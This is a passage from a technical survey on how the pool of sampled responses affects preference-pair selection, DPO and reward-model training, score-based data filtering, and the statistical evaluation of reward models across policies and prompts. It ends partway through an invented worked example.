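When a preference pair consists of the best and worst responses in a pool, a larger pool tends to raise the score of the best and lower the score of the worst. If scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best and worst of 5 responses average 1.16σ above and below the mean, compared with 2.75σ for 200 responses. To separate the two effects, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and selected seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to μ + 2σ, μ + σ, μ, μ − σ and μ − 2σ. They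 made a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings and trained four policies on each dataset, producing 84 models.

Training worked best when the chosen response was at μ + 2σ or the maximum and the rejected response was at μ − 2σ. For the instruction-tuned Llama, pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ gave a win rate of 48.2 percent, about 3 points higher than the conventional recipe. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave only 34.6 percent. No pairing made a policy worse than it was before training.

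A win rate near 48 percent on 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and picking the best of 21 datasets exaggerates that dataset's lead, so the 3-point gain is uncertain for any one policy. The pattern's recurrence across policies and the 14-point loss from pairs with similar scores are better evidence.

Best-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy, so Xiao and colleagues suggest that these pairs cause overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may be so bad that a policy can learn to avoid it without learning much about ordinary mistakes.

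They also tried choosing the responses closest to 3σ and 4σ from the mean and found no difference from using the best and worst responses. This adds little evidence, because about three in four normally distributed pools of 200 contain no response below μ − 3σ, and in those pools the response closest to that point is the worst one.

Xiao and colleagues recommend using the highest-scoring of all n samples as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of 5 random samples as the rejected one. Policies improved as n grew, up to a point. Xiao and colleagues describe the worst of 5 as a stand-in for a score two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ). Under a normal distribution, however, it averages μ − 1.16σ, and reaching μ − 2σ would take about 28 samples. Real scores are often skewed, which could narrow the difference. The method may work mainly because the rejected responses stay the same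 as the pool grows.

Other experiments also suggest that the first few extra responses help most. Wang and colleagues found that results leveled off at about five responses per prompt. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that larger pools kept improving results, but by smaller and smaller amounts, when the training loss compared one chosen response with several rejected ones.

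Jin and colleagues also trained a small Gemma model over three rounds and tested whether keeping responses from earlier rounds helped. With only the current round's two responses per prompt, the win rate was 66.6 percent, or 55.1 percent after controlling for length. Keeping all earlier responses raised these rates to 72.5 and 56.0 percent. Most of the gain disappears after controlling for length, so the policy may mainly have learned to write longer answers. Keeping old responses also enlarged the pool from two to as many as six, which widens the expected gap between the best and worst responses from 1.1σ to 2.5σ. The gain may therefore have come from the larger pool rather than from the older responses.

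### When close pairs help

Close pairs hurt in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, but Jin and colleagues found that they helped on grade-school mathematics. They trained a mathematics model with a correct solution as the chosen response and varied the rejected one. A random response to an unrelated prompt worked worst, followed by a response to a related prompt, then a wrong solution sampled at a high temperature. A wrong solution sampled at a moderate temperature, which was the hardest to tell from a correct one, worked best.

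The reliability of the labels may explain the difference. A mathematics answer is right or wrong however similar two solutions look, but a reward model's ranking becomes less reliable as the scores get closer. In the noise model with equal quality and noise spreads, if two responses score one standard deviation apart, as in the pairing of μ + 2σ with μ + σ, the higher-scoring one is truly better 76 percent of the time. About a quarter of the labels in that dataset would therefore be wrong. If the scores are four standard deviations apart, as in the pairing of μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ, the higher-scoring response is better 99.8 percent of the time.

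Xiao and colleagues give a different explanation, that the policy cannot learn a clear distinction from such similar pairs. Both explanations could be true, and relabeling the close pairs with a more reliable judge would help to separate their effects.

### Temperature when sampling training pairs

Temperature affects how different the two responses in a pair are and how closely they resemble what the policy normally writes. Wang and colleagues measure this resemblance with a consistency weight. For each token in a response, they divide the probability π(token) that the policy gives it by the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens. They then take the geometric mean over the response:

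w = exp( average over tokens of log( π(token) / Σ π(v)² ) )

Suppose the policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The sum of squares is 0.68, so the more likely token contributes 0.8/0.68 = 1.18 and the other contributes 0.2/0.68 = 0.29. If the policy samples many such tokens at temperature 1, the weight w settles near 0.89. The policy's own responses usually have a weight above 0.9, and those from other models below 0.6.

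In the temperature experiment, the stronger model Qwen2.5-72B generated the first four tokens of each response, and the policy, Gemma-2-9B, generated the rest. ArmoRM then selected the best and worst of five responses.

| Temperature | Consistency weight | Score gap within pairs | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 70.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.0153 | 71.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.0157 | 72.4% |
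| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.0162 | 70.6% |

The average score hardly changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that a low temperature makes the two responses too similar and a high one makes them too unlike the policy's usual text. The first two measures do move steadily in opposite directions. But the win rates differ by at most 1.8 points, and each has a standard error of about 1.6, so the experiment does not show that 0.7 is the best setting.

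Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern with Mistral-7B. Lowering the temperature to about 1 improved the trained policy because the rejected responses became more convincing. Lowering it much further made the responses less varied and the policy worse. From a search between 0.8 and 1.2, they chose 1.0 for the base version of Mistral and 0.8 for the instruction-tuned one. The best temperature seems to depend on the policy, so a setting from one paper may not suit another model.

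### Near-identical pairs and falling probabilities

A close pair can cause a further problem in DPO, even when its label is correct. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy before training, and β controls how strongly the loss discourages large changes. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. If the chosen response's probability halves and the rejected response's probability is divided by ten, the loss drops by the same amount as if the chosen response's probability had stayed the same and the rejected response's had been divided by five.

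*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) cites a finding by Pal and colleagues (2024) that this kind of training often makes both responses less likely. It also cites another paper by Razin and colleagues (2025), which found that the lost probability moves to responses unlike those in the training data, which can make long training runs unstable.

DPO training can make the chosen response less likely because real policies share parameters between responses. If each response had its own adjustable logit, training would raise the chosen response's logit, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the others unchanged, so the chosen response could not become less likely. Suppose instead that the policy computes each response's logit as the dot product of a vector for that response and a hidden state h that represents the prompt. A DPO update moves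 h in the direction of the chosen response's vector minus the rejected response's vector. If the two vectors are almost the same, this difference is small and may point toward an unrelated response's vector.

For example, suppose the vectors are (1, 0.1) for the correct coat price, 61.20; (1, −0.1) for a wrong price, 62.10; and (0, 1) for another wrong price, 60. The first vector minus the second is (0, 0.2). Adding ten times this difference to h raises the logit of 61.20 by 0.2, lowers that of 62.10 by 0.2 and raises that of 60 by 2.

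| Answer | Role in the pair | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61.20 | Chosen | 40% | 21% |
| 62.10 | Rejected | 40% | 14% |
| 60 | Not in the pair | 20% | 64% |

The loss falls because 61.20 is now more likely relative to 62.10, but the policy has become worse. These vectors are invented to show the mechanism, and real training updates many other parameters. Similar text does not always have similar vectors, and two very different texts can get the same reward score. *Finding the Sweet Spot* reports poor results from pairs with similar scores, but for these reasons those results are not direct evidence of this problem.

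Matrenok and colleagues avoid relative comparisons by giving each response its own target. They compute its quantile q, the share of the original policy's responses that score no higher, and train the policy toward

log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = q/β − log( β(exp(1/β) − 1) )

With β = 0.1, the target is about +1.3 for a response at the 90th percentile and −2.7 for one at the median. A response above roughly the 77th percentile should become more likely, regardless of the other responses in the dataset. The method still depends on a pool because it computes the quantile from a sample of the original policy's responses.

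On LeetCode programming problems, the trained policy passed an average of 32.7 percent of tests, compared with 30.2 percent for DPO. The lead is modest given the reported margins of 1.0 and 1.4 points. The result supports using individual scores for code, but it does not show how much near-identical pairs contribute to DPO's problems.

### Pairs from the policy and from stronger models

A stronger model can supply better responses than the policy can write, but training on them may work less well because the policy would rarely produce them. Wang and colleagues compared responses from a stronger model with the policy's own, using the best and worst of five responses in each case. They also tested continuations, in which the stronger model writes the first few tokens and the policy writes the rest. The table gives length-controlled win rates after DPO.

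| Policy and prompts | Stronger model | Its responses | The policy's responses | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.9% | 48.1% | 50.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-72B | 65.8% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.9% | 68.4% | 70.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, UltraFeedback | Athene-70B | 57.2% | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-72B | 53.0% | 56.7% | 64.0% |

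The policy's own responses always did better than the stronger model's in this table, usually by 1 to 4 points. The gap was 11 points with Athene-70B, so the choice of outside model can matter more than the choice between on-policy and off-policy data. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the two sources did about equally well, at 50.4 and 50.7 percent.

The order reversed for a version of Mistral-7B with little post-training. DPO on Qwen's responses gave it a significantly higher win rate than DPO on its own responses. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Qwen's responses, which had much higher reward scores. A weak policy probably gains more from good examples and has less of an established style to disrupt.

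Continuations gave the best results in every row, but the comparison favors them somewhat. Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of starting tokens for continuations but took the on-policy settings from earlier work.

They also tested the hybrid recipe with WPO, a variant of DPO that gives more weight to responses the policy is likely to write. It worked well for Gemma, at 72.3 percent, but Llama reached only 36.1 percent. Llama also did badly with continuations and WPO, at 37.4 percent, so WPO probably contributed more to Llama's low scores than the stronger model's responses did.

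### Pairs for training a reward model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, compared pairs from the two sources as training data for a reward model, which then guided reinforcement learning. Their theory gives a reason to include very good responses in that data. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and β is 0.2, the best tenth of the responses ends up with 40 percent of the probability and the worst tenth with 0.4 percent. Errors in scoring the best responses therefore do far more damage, but the original policy rarely produces such responses.

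Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B-Base or Gemini 2.5 Pro write two responses to each of 5,000 medical prompts at temperature 1, and GPT-4.1 chose the better response in each pair. They trained one Bradley-Terry reward model on the Qwen pairs, one on the Gemini pairs, and a third on both. They then used each reward model to train Qwen3-8B-Base.

GPT-4.1 compared the trained policy's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model, on 1,000 new prompts. HealthBench scored the policies separately against criteria written by experts.

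| Source of the pairs | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Gemini's responses alone gave the worst result on both measures. They were more useful as examples to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning on them produced a win rate of 25.8 percent without a reward model.

The win rate was almost 4 points higher with the combined sources, but the HealthBench score did not change. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra pairs taught the reward model to favor superficial features that the judge also favors. The combined set was also twice as large, and GPT-4.1 both labeled the pairs and judged the results. Another 5,000 on-policy pairs might have taught the reward model GPT-4.1's preferences just as well. Without that comparison, the result does not show that mixing the sources raised the win rate. Each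 win rate also has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which does not include variation between training runs.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others have successfully trained reward models on off-policy responses with much larger datasets, of up to 20 million samples. The poor result may therefore reflect the small dataset from one model more than a general limit of training on off-policy responses.

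The same kind of off-policy response helped when Zhang and colleagues used it to write rubrics, which list weighted criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 compared two strong responses, noted their differences and added criteria to the rubric. One pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, led to a win rate of 22.4 percent. One pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro led to 26.5 percent, and four pairs led to 31.4 percent. Four pairs from a pool of 16 leading models raised the win rate to 34.4 percent and the HealthBench score to 0.351.

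A rubric can cover medical content without covering the style that marks a response as Gemini's, so using off-policy responses with a rubric probably carries less risk of rewarding their style. The result also shows that a pool's value depends on what developers extract from it, since pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro were a poor basis for one type of reward model and a good one for another.

### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

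Pairs that are on-policy at the start of training become off-policy as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* keeps the original pairs and labels but gives each pair a new weight when it retrains the reward model:

weight = [ π(y⁺) π(y⁻) ] / [ π₀(y⁺) π₀(y⁻) ]

If the current policy is twice as likely as the original to write the chosen response and three times as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 6. With unlimited data, the weighted loss equals the loss on pairs newly sampled from the current policy. In practice, a few pairs can get very large weights and dominate training.

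To prevent this, the language-model experiments raise each weight to the power 0.001. A pair that has become 10²⁰ times as likely then counts only 5 percent more than an unchanged pair, so the reweighted data is very close to the original data.

The full method still improved results considerably on a summarization task with the small model Pythia-1B. Its summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for PPO. But the method also changes the KL penalty, so that each stage keeps the policy close to the policy from the end of the previous stage instead of the original one. In an ablation with one random seed, PPO scored 59.6 percent, PPO with only the new penalty scored 67.5 percent, and the full method scored 71.7 percent. About two-thirds of the gain thus came from the penalty, which does not involve the preference pairs, so the experiment is weaker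 evidence for correcting the pool than the full improvement suggests.

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collect new responses from the current policy but no new labels. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the average score for a prompt. Responses well above this average become positive examples, those well below it become negative ones, and training pushes the two groups further apart. SAVE skips responses near the average at first and admits more of them as training goes on.

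SAVE raised a reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3 percent. Training a policy with the improved reward model raised the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 51.7 to 54.2 percent. These gains are encouraging because the reward model supplied its own labels, which could have reinforced its mistakes. If the reward model overrates a bad response, SAVE treats that response as a positive example and raises its score further. The benchmarks contain responses from other models, so a direct test would measure accuracy on the current policy's responses with independent labels.

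### Filtering across prompts

Building preference pairs only requires comparing responses to the same prompt. Developers also filter whole datasets, for example by keeping the highest-scoring 30 percent of responses, which requires comparing responses to different prompts.

Pairwise accuracy, best-of-n choices and the Bradley-Terry loss depend only on score differences within a prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change them. But it shifts those scores relative to the scores for other prompts. The table shows an invented example in which a developer keeps two of four responses.

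| Response | Human rating | Raw score | Score minus prompt average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, first | 4 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Prompt 1, second | 3 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| Prompt 2, first | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 2, second | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Filtering on the raw scores selects both responses to prompt 1, with an average rating of 3.5. After subtraction, the filter selects the first response to each prompt, and the average falls to 3.0. The scores order the responses within each prompt correctly both before and after subtraction.

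Since Bradley-Terry training never fixes this constant, a developer might reasonably treat it as arbitrary and subtract it. To test such changes, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski developed Poolwise, an evaluation that selects a fixed share of a whole pool and measures the quality of the selected responses with outside labels. They used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer2, with four human-rated responses each. For each prompt, they generated twelve separate reference responses and subtracted the average score of these references from the score of each rated response, a method called reference centering.

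Randomly selected responses had an average rating of 2.83 on a scale from 0 to 4. The top 30 percent by raw score averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the reward model. Centering lowered these averages for all six models.

| Reward model | Share of selection replaced | Rating of responses removed | Rating of responses added | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.33 |
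| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.26 |
| URM-8B | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.15 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.13 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.07 |

The last column is the share replaced multiplied by the difference in rating between the added and removed responses. Centering mostly moved places from prompts with good responses to prompts with bad ones. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected responses that were 0.10 and 0.22 points worse, respectively, after centering.

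The constant evidently contains useful information. A reward model scores every prompt with the same parameters, so what it learns about good answers to one prompt can affect its scores on another. Across HelpSteer prompts, average scores correlated with average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took the scores and ratings from different responses to each prompt, the correlation was still 0.22 to 0.31. The correlation between two halves of the human ratings was only 0.38.

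A filter with perfect knowledge of the ratings could have reached an average of 3.73. About nine-tenths of the reward models' shortfall came from how many responses they selected from each prompt, and a tenth from ordering responses wrongly within a prompt. The 3.73 is too optimistic, because each rating came from one person and includes some luck. But the split suggests that a benchmark limited to within-prompt comparisons misses most of what determines how well this kind of filtering works.

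The effect also appeared with other measures of quality. With centering, the selected responses followed checkable instructions 6 to 11 percentage points less often. For news summaries, centering lowered coverage of key content for five of the six reward models and made almost no difference for the sixth, ArmoRM.

### Who writes the reference responses

Reference centering adds a second pool, so the result also depends on which models write the references. Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B each wrote six of the twelve references. Using only Qwen's six lowered the average rating of the selected responses by a further 0.03 to 0.09 points, while using only Llama's six changed it by between −0.04 and +0.04. With six references from Phi-3.5-mini, the rating fell less than with six from either of the other models, but adding them to the original twelve made little difference.

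Part of the loss comes from estimating the prompt average with few responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried centering each response on the other rated responses to its prompt. The loss was 0.19 to 0.30 points with one other response and 0.14 to 0.21 with three. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of responses gives a loss of 0.10 to 0.17 points, so better estimates would reduce the loss but probably not eliminate it.

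More elaborate corrections did not help much either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a formula that weighted the reference average and each response's distance from it separately. On new prompts, using this formula instead of raw scores changed the average rating by between −0.01 and +0.02. For these reward models, raw scores worked as well as any correction tested.

The same raw score cutoff can still keep a different share of responses when the dataset changes. A cutoff that kept 30 percent of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35 percent in the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same cutoff kept 46 to 60 percent for five of the six models. A developer who wants to keep a fixed share needs to reset the cutoff for each pool.

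### Training a reward model to compare prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether training can improve comparisons across prompts. When a reward model learns to predict ratings, its error on each response is its score minus the rating. The average squared error for a prompt has two parts:

average squared error = variance of the errors + (average score − average rating)²

The first part concerns differences between responses to the same prompt, and the second concerns the prompt's overall level. If two responses have ratings of 4 and 2 but scores of 3 and 1, both errors are −1. Their variance is zero, so the whole squared error of 1 comes from the overall level.

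Three versions of the same Qwen3 model were trained on 5,239 prompts with four rated responses each. One used the full error, another omitted its second part, and the third used average ratings shuffled between prompts. Each version had five random seeds, with the same starting parameters and data order across versions.

At 1.7 billion parameters, omitting the second part slightly raised pairwise accuracy, from 75.3 to 76.1 percent, but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.118 points (95 percent interval 0.072 to 0.160). The version with shuffled averages also selected responses rated 0.111 points lower than the full version's, so it matters that the averages are correct, not just that a second part is present.

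The two goals do not always conflict. When the researchers trained on pairs from HelpSteer2, the full error gave the highest pairwise accuracy of the three versions (68.1 percent, compared with 65.0 without the second part) and the best selection. The model trained with the full error selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than those selected by a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

There is still no evidence that better-rated data improves the model trained on it, although it should. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered one training pool with raw scores and again with centered scores. The two filtered sets shared a little under half of their contents. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with DPO on each set, and a judge preferred the trained policies to the original only 50 to 51 percent of the time. Neither policy was detectably better than the other. The test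 could easily have missed a difference, because the judges often reversed their verdicts when the responses swapped places.

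## How to test and report pool sensitivity

Researchers can measure pool sensitivity by evaluating the same reward models on several pools that differ in known ways and reporting how the results change. They already follow some of the steps below, and others come from work on search engines and text summarization. The procedure as a whole is an untested proposal.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Match the main pool to the intended use | Published practice |
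| Disclose how the team built the pool | Published in parts; the full list is a proposal |
| Cross policies, temperatures and duplicate removal | Proposal |
| Leave out one policy at a time | Adapted from information retrieval |
| Report accuracy by size of quality gap | Published practice |
| Count the reward-model pairs whose order changes | Adapted from information retrieval |
| Resample prompts and policies together | Published for summarization metrics; using it for reward models is a proposal |

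### Pooling in information retrieval

Researchers who evaluate search systems have dealt with a similar problem for decades. At the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of workshops that began in 1992, many systems search the same documents. Assessors can't read a million documents for every query, so they judge only a pool of the top results from the participating systems and treat everything else as irrelevant. A later system that finds relevant documents outside the pool gets no credit for them.

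Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, concluded that the measured order of TREC systems was reliable, although the pools had probably missed many relevant documents. To measure the pools' bias, Zobel removed the relevant documents that only one system had contributed, rescored that system as if it had arrived after the pool was built, and repeated this for each system. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, call this the leave-out-uniques test. They prefer a stricter version that removes the relevant documents that only one research group contributed, because systems from the same group often return nearly the same documents.

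In four TREC collections, these tests changed scores by an average of 0.5 to 2.2 percent, about as much as a change of assessors or queries would. In two cross-language collections, the average changes were 6.3 and 8.0 percent. One unusual system in 2005 contributed about 405 relevant documents that no other system had found, and without them its score would have fallen from 0.266 to 0.202. Buckley and colleagues traced the problem to a pool that was too small for the collection and was filled with documents containing the query's title words.

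If all the systems are similar, each contributes few unique documents, so the test finds no bias even when the pool lacks a whole class of relevant documents. The test would have the same weakness on a reward model benchmark with responses from only one model family. *Overview of the TREC 2023 NeuCLIR Track* (2024) found that a pool built only from systems that searched several languages together was less reusable than one that also included systems searching a single language. Adding the organizers' own baseline systems made the results more stable.

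*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) applied the stricter test to 11 retrieval systems on four benchmarks. Leaving out one model family at a time reversed the order of 10, 8, 1 and 0 pairs of systems on the respective benchmarks. Judging the new documents with GPT-4.1 instead of assuming they were irrelevant removed all 19 reversals.

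The comparison between search systems and reward models is imperfect. A search system contributes documents to the pool and is itself scored, but reward models are scored on responses that policies write. Responses that no one sampled are also left out of the evaluation rather than counted as wrong, which disadvantages reward models that would have scored them accurately.

Pairwise measures do not solve this problem. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, randomly discarded up to 99 percent of the judgments and found that standard measures gave unstable rankings. They proposed a measure, bpref, that ignores unjudged documents and counts how often documents judged irrelevant rank above those judged relevant. Bpref, which closely resembles pairwise accuracy on right–wrong pairs, was more robust. But they tested it with random deletion, which leaves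 a fair sample of the judgments, unlike leaving out a policy.

### Matching the main pool to the use

The main pool should contain the kind of responses that the reward model will score in practice.

| Use | Main pool | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | The usual number of responses per prompt, from the deployed policy at its usual settings | Share of the possible improvement captured |
| Reinforcement learning | Responses from the policy before training and at later checkpoints | Accuracy, ordinary or harm-aware, and reward variance at each stage |
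| Data filtering | The whole unfiltered dataset | Average quality of the responses kept |
| Comparing language models | Responses from those models to the same prompts | Agreement with the reference ranking, especially among close models |

Landesberg's data show why the measure must also match the use. The judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores captured only 21 percent of the improvement that perfect best-of-4 selection would give over random choice. In a separate best-of-2 test, having the judge compare the two responses directly raised the share captured from 21 to 61 percent. Landesberg recommends that audits of best-of-n selection report how well the scores order responses to the same prompt, how often scores tie, and how much of the possible improvement they capture.

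### What to disclose

Readers need enough detail to build a similar pool. A full description would cover:

- **Policies:** the exact version of each model, the sampling date, and any instructions that shaped the responses.
- **Decoding:** temperature, top-p, length limit and stopping rule.
- **Responses per prompt:** the number from each policy, before and after filtering.
- **Filters:** every rule for discarding prompts or responses, and the share that each rule removed.
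- **Duplicates:** the definition and threshold, the share of pairs that met it, and what the team did with them.
- **Pairing rule:** all pairs, one fixed pair or a sample, and whether both responses can come from the same policy.
- **Tie rule:** how the team handled ties in the labels and in the scores, with the share of each.
- **Reference labels:** who or what supplied them, and how often repeated labels agreed.

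Several papers already report parts of this list. Malik and colleagues give the prompt source, generation method and filter for each domain of RewardBench 2. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* reports its policy, both temperatures, the top-p value, a 160-token limit and pool sizes from 2 to 32. A share of duplicates means little unless the paper defines "duplicate", because definitions range from identical text in Zhang and colleagues to equal rewards in *Vector Policy Optimization*.

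Many papers omit even simpler information. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once. Between 46 and 67 percent reported any uncertainty.

Anand also describes a fault that could distort a pool. The service that ran the judges stored their answers, and at first 99.8 percent of repeated requests returned an exact copy of an earlier answer. If this happened while a team was sampling candidates, each policy's responses would appear to have almost no variety. Checking for exact copies right after sampling would reveal the fault.

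### Crossing policies and temperatures

Suppose a team samples four policies at three temperatures each, which gives 12 pools on the same prompts. Removing near-duplicates from each pool gives 12 more pools without new responses or labels. The team then scores all 24 pools with every reward model.

Changing one factor at a time would take fewer pools but could miss effects that depend on how factors combine. A temperature of 1.5 made one Llama model incoherent but barely affected a policy trained with GRPO. A team that varied temperature only for the GRPO policy would wrongly conclude that temperature hardly matters.

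The policies should include the one the team plans to use, and the others should come from different families. A few pools that mix several policies' responses to each prompt would show whether a reward model distinguishes between policies better than between responses from the same policy.

The prompts need to stay the same across pools, but keeping only those with both right and wrong responses leaves a different set for each policy. The team can report results on the prompts that pass this filter in every pool, and how many there are, since this common set may be small and unusual.

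### Leaving out one policy at a time

For each policy, the team computes the reward models' scores twice, first without that policy's responses and then on those responses alone. The first set of scores shows whether a conclusion depends on that policy. Comparing the two sets shows whether the rest of the pool would have predicted the order of the reward models on a new policy. The team should remove closely related policies together, as in the stricter version of the TREC test.

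The dataset therefore has to record which policy wrote each response. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020) explains that the standard leave-out test did not work for its collections, because the process for choosing which documents to judge did not depend on which systems had found them.

A single very weak policy can have a large effect on correlations. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, removing two outliers from 22 English-to-German translation systems lowered one metric's correlation with human ratings from 0.92 to −0.01. The paper identifies outliers by a fixed rule, based only on the human scores s:

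z = (s − median) / (1.483 × median of |s − median|)

A system is an outlier if z is above 2.5 or below −2.5. The rule does not use the metric's scores, because a system whose metric score is badly wrong is useful evidence against the metric. A team evaluating reward models could apply the same rule to the average quality of each policy and publish results with and without the outliers.

### Accuracy by size of quality gap

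A reward model is less accurate on a pool with more close pairs, even if its scoring errors stay the same. Reporting accuracy separately for close and wide pairs shows how much of a difference in accuracy between pools comes from their mix of pairs.

If accuracy within the groups also differs between pools, the reward model's errors have changed with the pool. To compare reward models fairly, the team can fix the group boundaries in advance and average each model's group accuracies with the same weights in every pool.

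This requires graded labels or several votes per pair, and errors in those labels will put some pairs in the wrong group.

### Why resampling prompts is not enough

Most confidence intervals come from resampling prompts, so they measure how much the result would change with other prompts but not with other policies.

Suppose a team measures how far one reward model leads another in accuracy, using P prompts and K policies. If the lead varies between prompts, between policies, and between combinations of the two, the variance of its average is

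σ²(prompts)/P + σ²(policies)/K + σ²(combinations)/(PK)

Adding prompts reduces the first and last terms but leaves the middle one unchanged. For example, suppose the lead has a standard deviation of 4 points across policies and the team uses four policies. The policies alone then contribute a standard error of 2 points. If the prompts contribute 0.8 points, the combined standard error is 2.2. A lead of 3 points is almost four standard errors above zero if the team counts only the variation from prompts, but 1.4 if it also counts the variation from policies.

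Anand makes the same argument about judges. Benchmark results vary with the choice of judge, and adding prompts can't reduce the error this causes. With one judge giving scores from 0 to 5, the reliability of MT-Bench levels off at 0.80 for a group of six current judges and at 0.60 when the group includes three others. Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences between the systems. When judges instead compared responses directly in both orders, the limit rose to 0.99. The extra term may therefore be small in some designs, so its size has to be measured.

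Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested how far ordinary confidence intervals fall short of their stated coverage. They repeatedly split both the summarization systems and the source documents into two halves. They used one half to compute a 95 percent interval for the correlation between a metric and human ratings, then checked whether the interval contained the correlation in the other half. In reward model evaluation, the systems correspond to policies, the documents to prompts and the metric to a reward model.

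| What they resampled | How often the interval contained the new correlation |
|---|---|
| Documents only | 58–73% |
| Systems only | 72–81% |
| Both | 82–98% |

Intervals from resampling only documents were far too narrow. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) shows that extra documents can help only a little. Scoring the full test sets instead of only the documents with human ratings narrowed the intervals by 12 to 14 percent when the researchers resampled both systems and documents, and by 1 to 6 percent when they resampled only systems.

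### How to resample prompts and policies together

The usual method is the pigeonhole bootstrap, described in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007). The team arranges the results in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each policy. It draws rows and columns separately, at random with replacement, and keeps the cells where they meet. If a prompt comes up twice and a policy three times, their cell counts six times. The team recomputes every score and ranking, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95 percent of the results.

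When pairs contain responses from two policies and resampling draws the same policy twice, the team has to leave out pairs that match a response with its own copy. The team also has to resample related policies as a group. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) does this for image and video models, resampling 11 model families along with the human raters and the scenes.

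No resampling method gives exactly the right variance for this kind of table, according to a proof by McCullagh cited in *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018). *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) calculates that if the results vary only between individual cells, the pigeonhole bootstrap's variance estimate is about three times too high, which makes the interval about 1.7 times too wide.

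Having few policies is a more serious problem, because resampling four policies can never produce a kind of response that none of them writes. Deutsch and colleagues also describe a permutation test that randomly swaps two metrics' scores for whole systems. With four policies there are only 16 possible swaps, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/16, or about 6 percent. The test needs at least five policies to reach the usual 5 percent threshold. A team with fewer should publish the result for each policy and treat any interval as rough.

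### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team tests reward models F, G and H on responses from policies X, Y and Z, each sampled at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0. This gives six response pools, and every pool contains one correct and one incorrect response to each of the same 1,000 prompts.

| Pool | Accuracy of F | Accuracy of G | Accuracy of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| X at 0.7 | 75% | 69% | 65% |
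| X at 1.0 | 78% | 71% | 67% |
| Y at 0.7 | 73% | 68% | 64% |
| Y at 1.0 | 75% | 71% | 66% |
| Z at 0.7 | 69% | 73% | 63% |
| Z at 1.0 | 72% | 75% | 64% |
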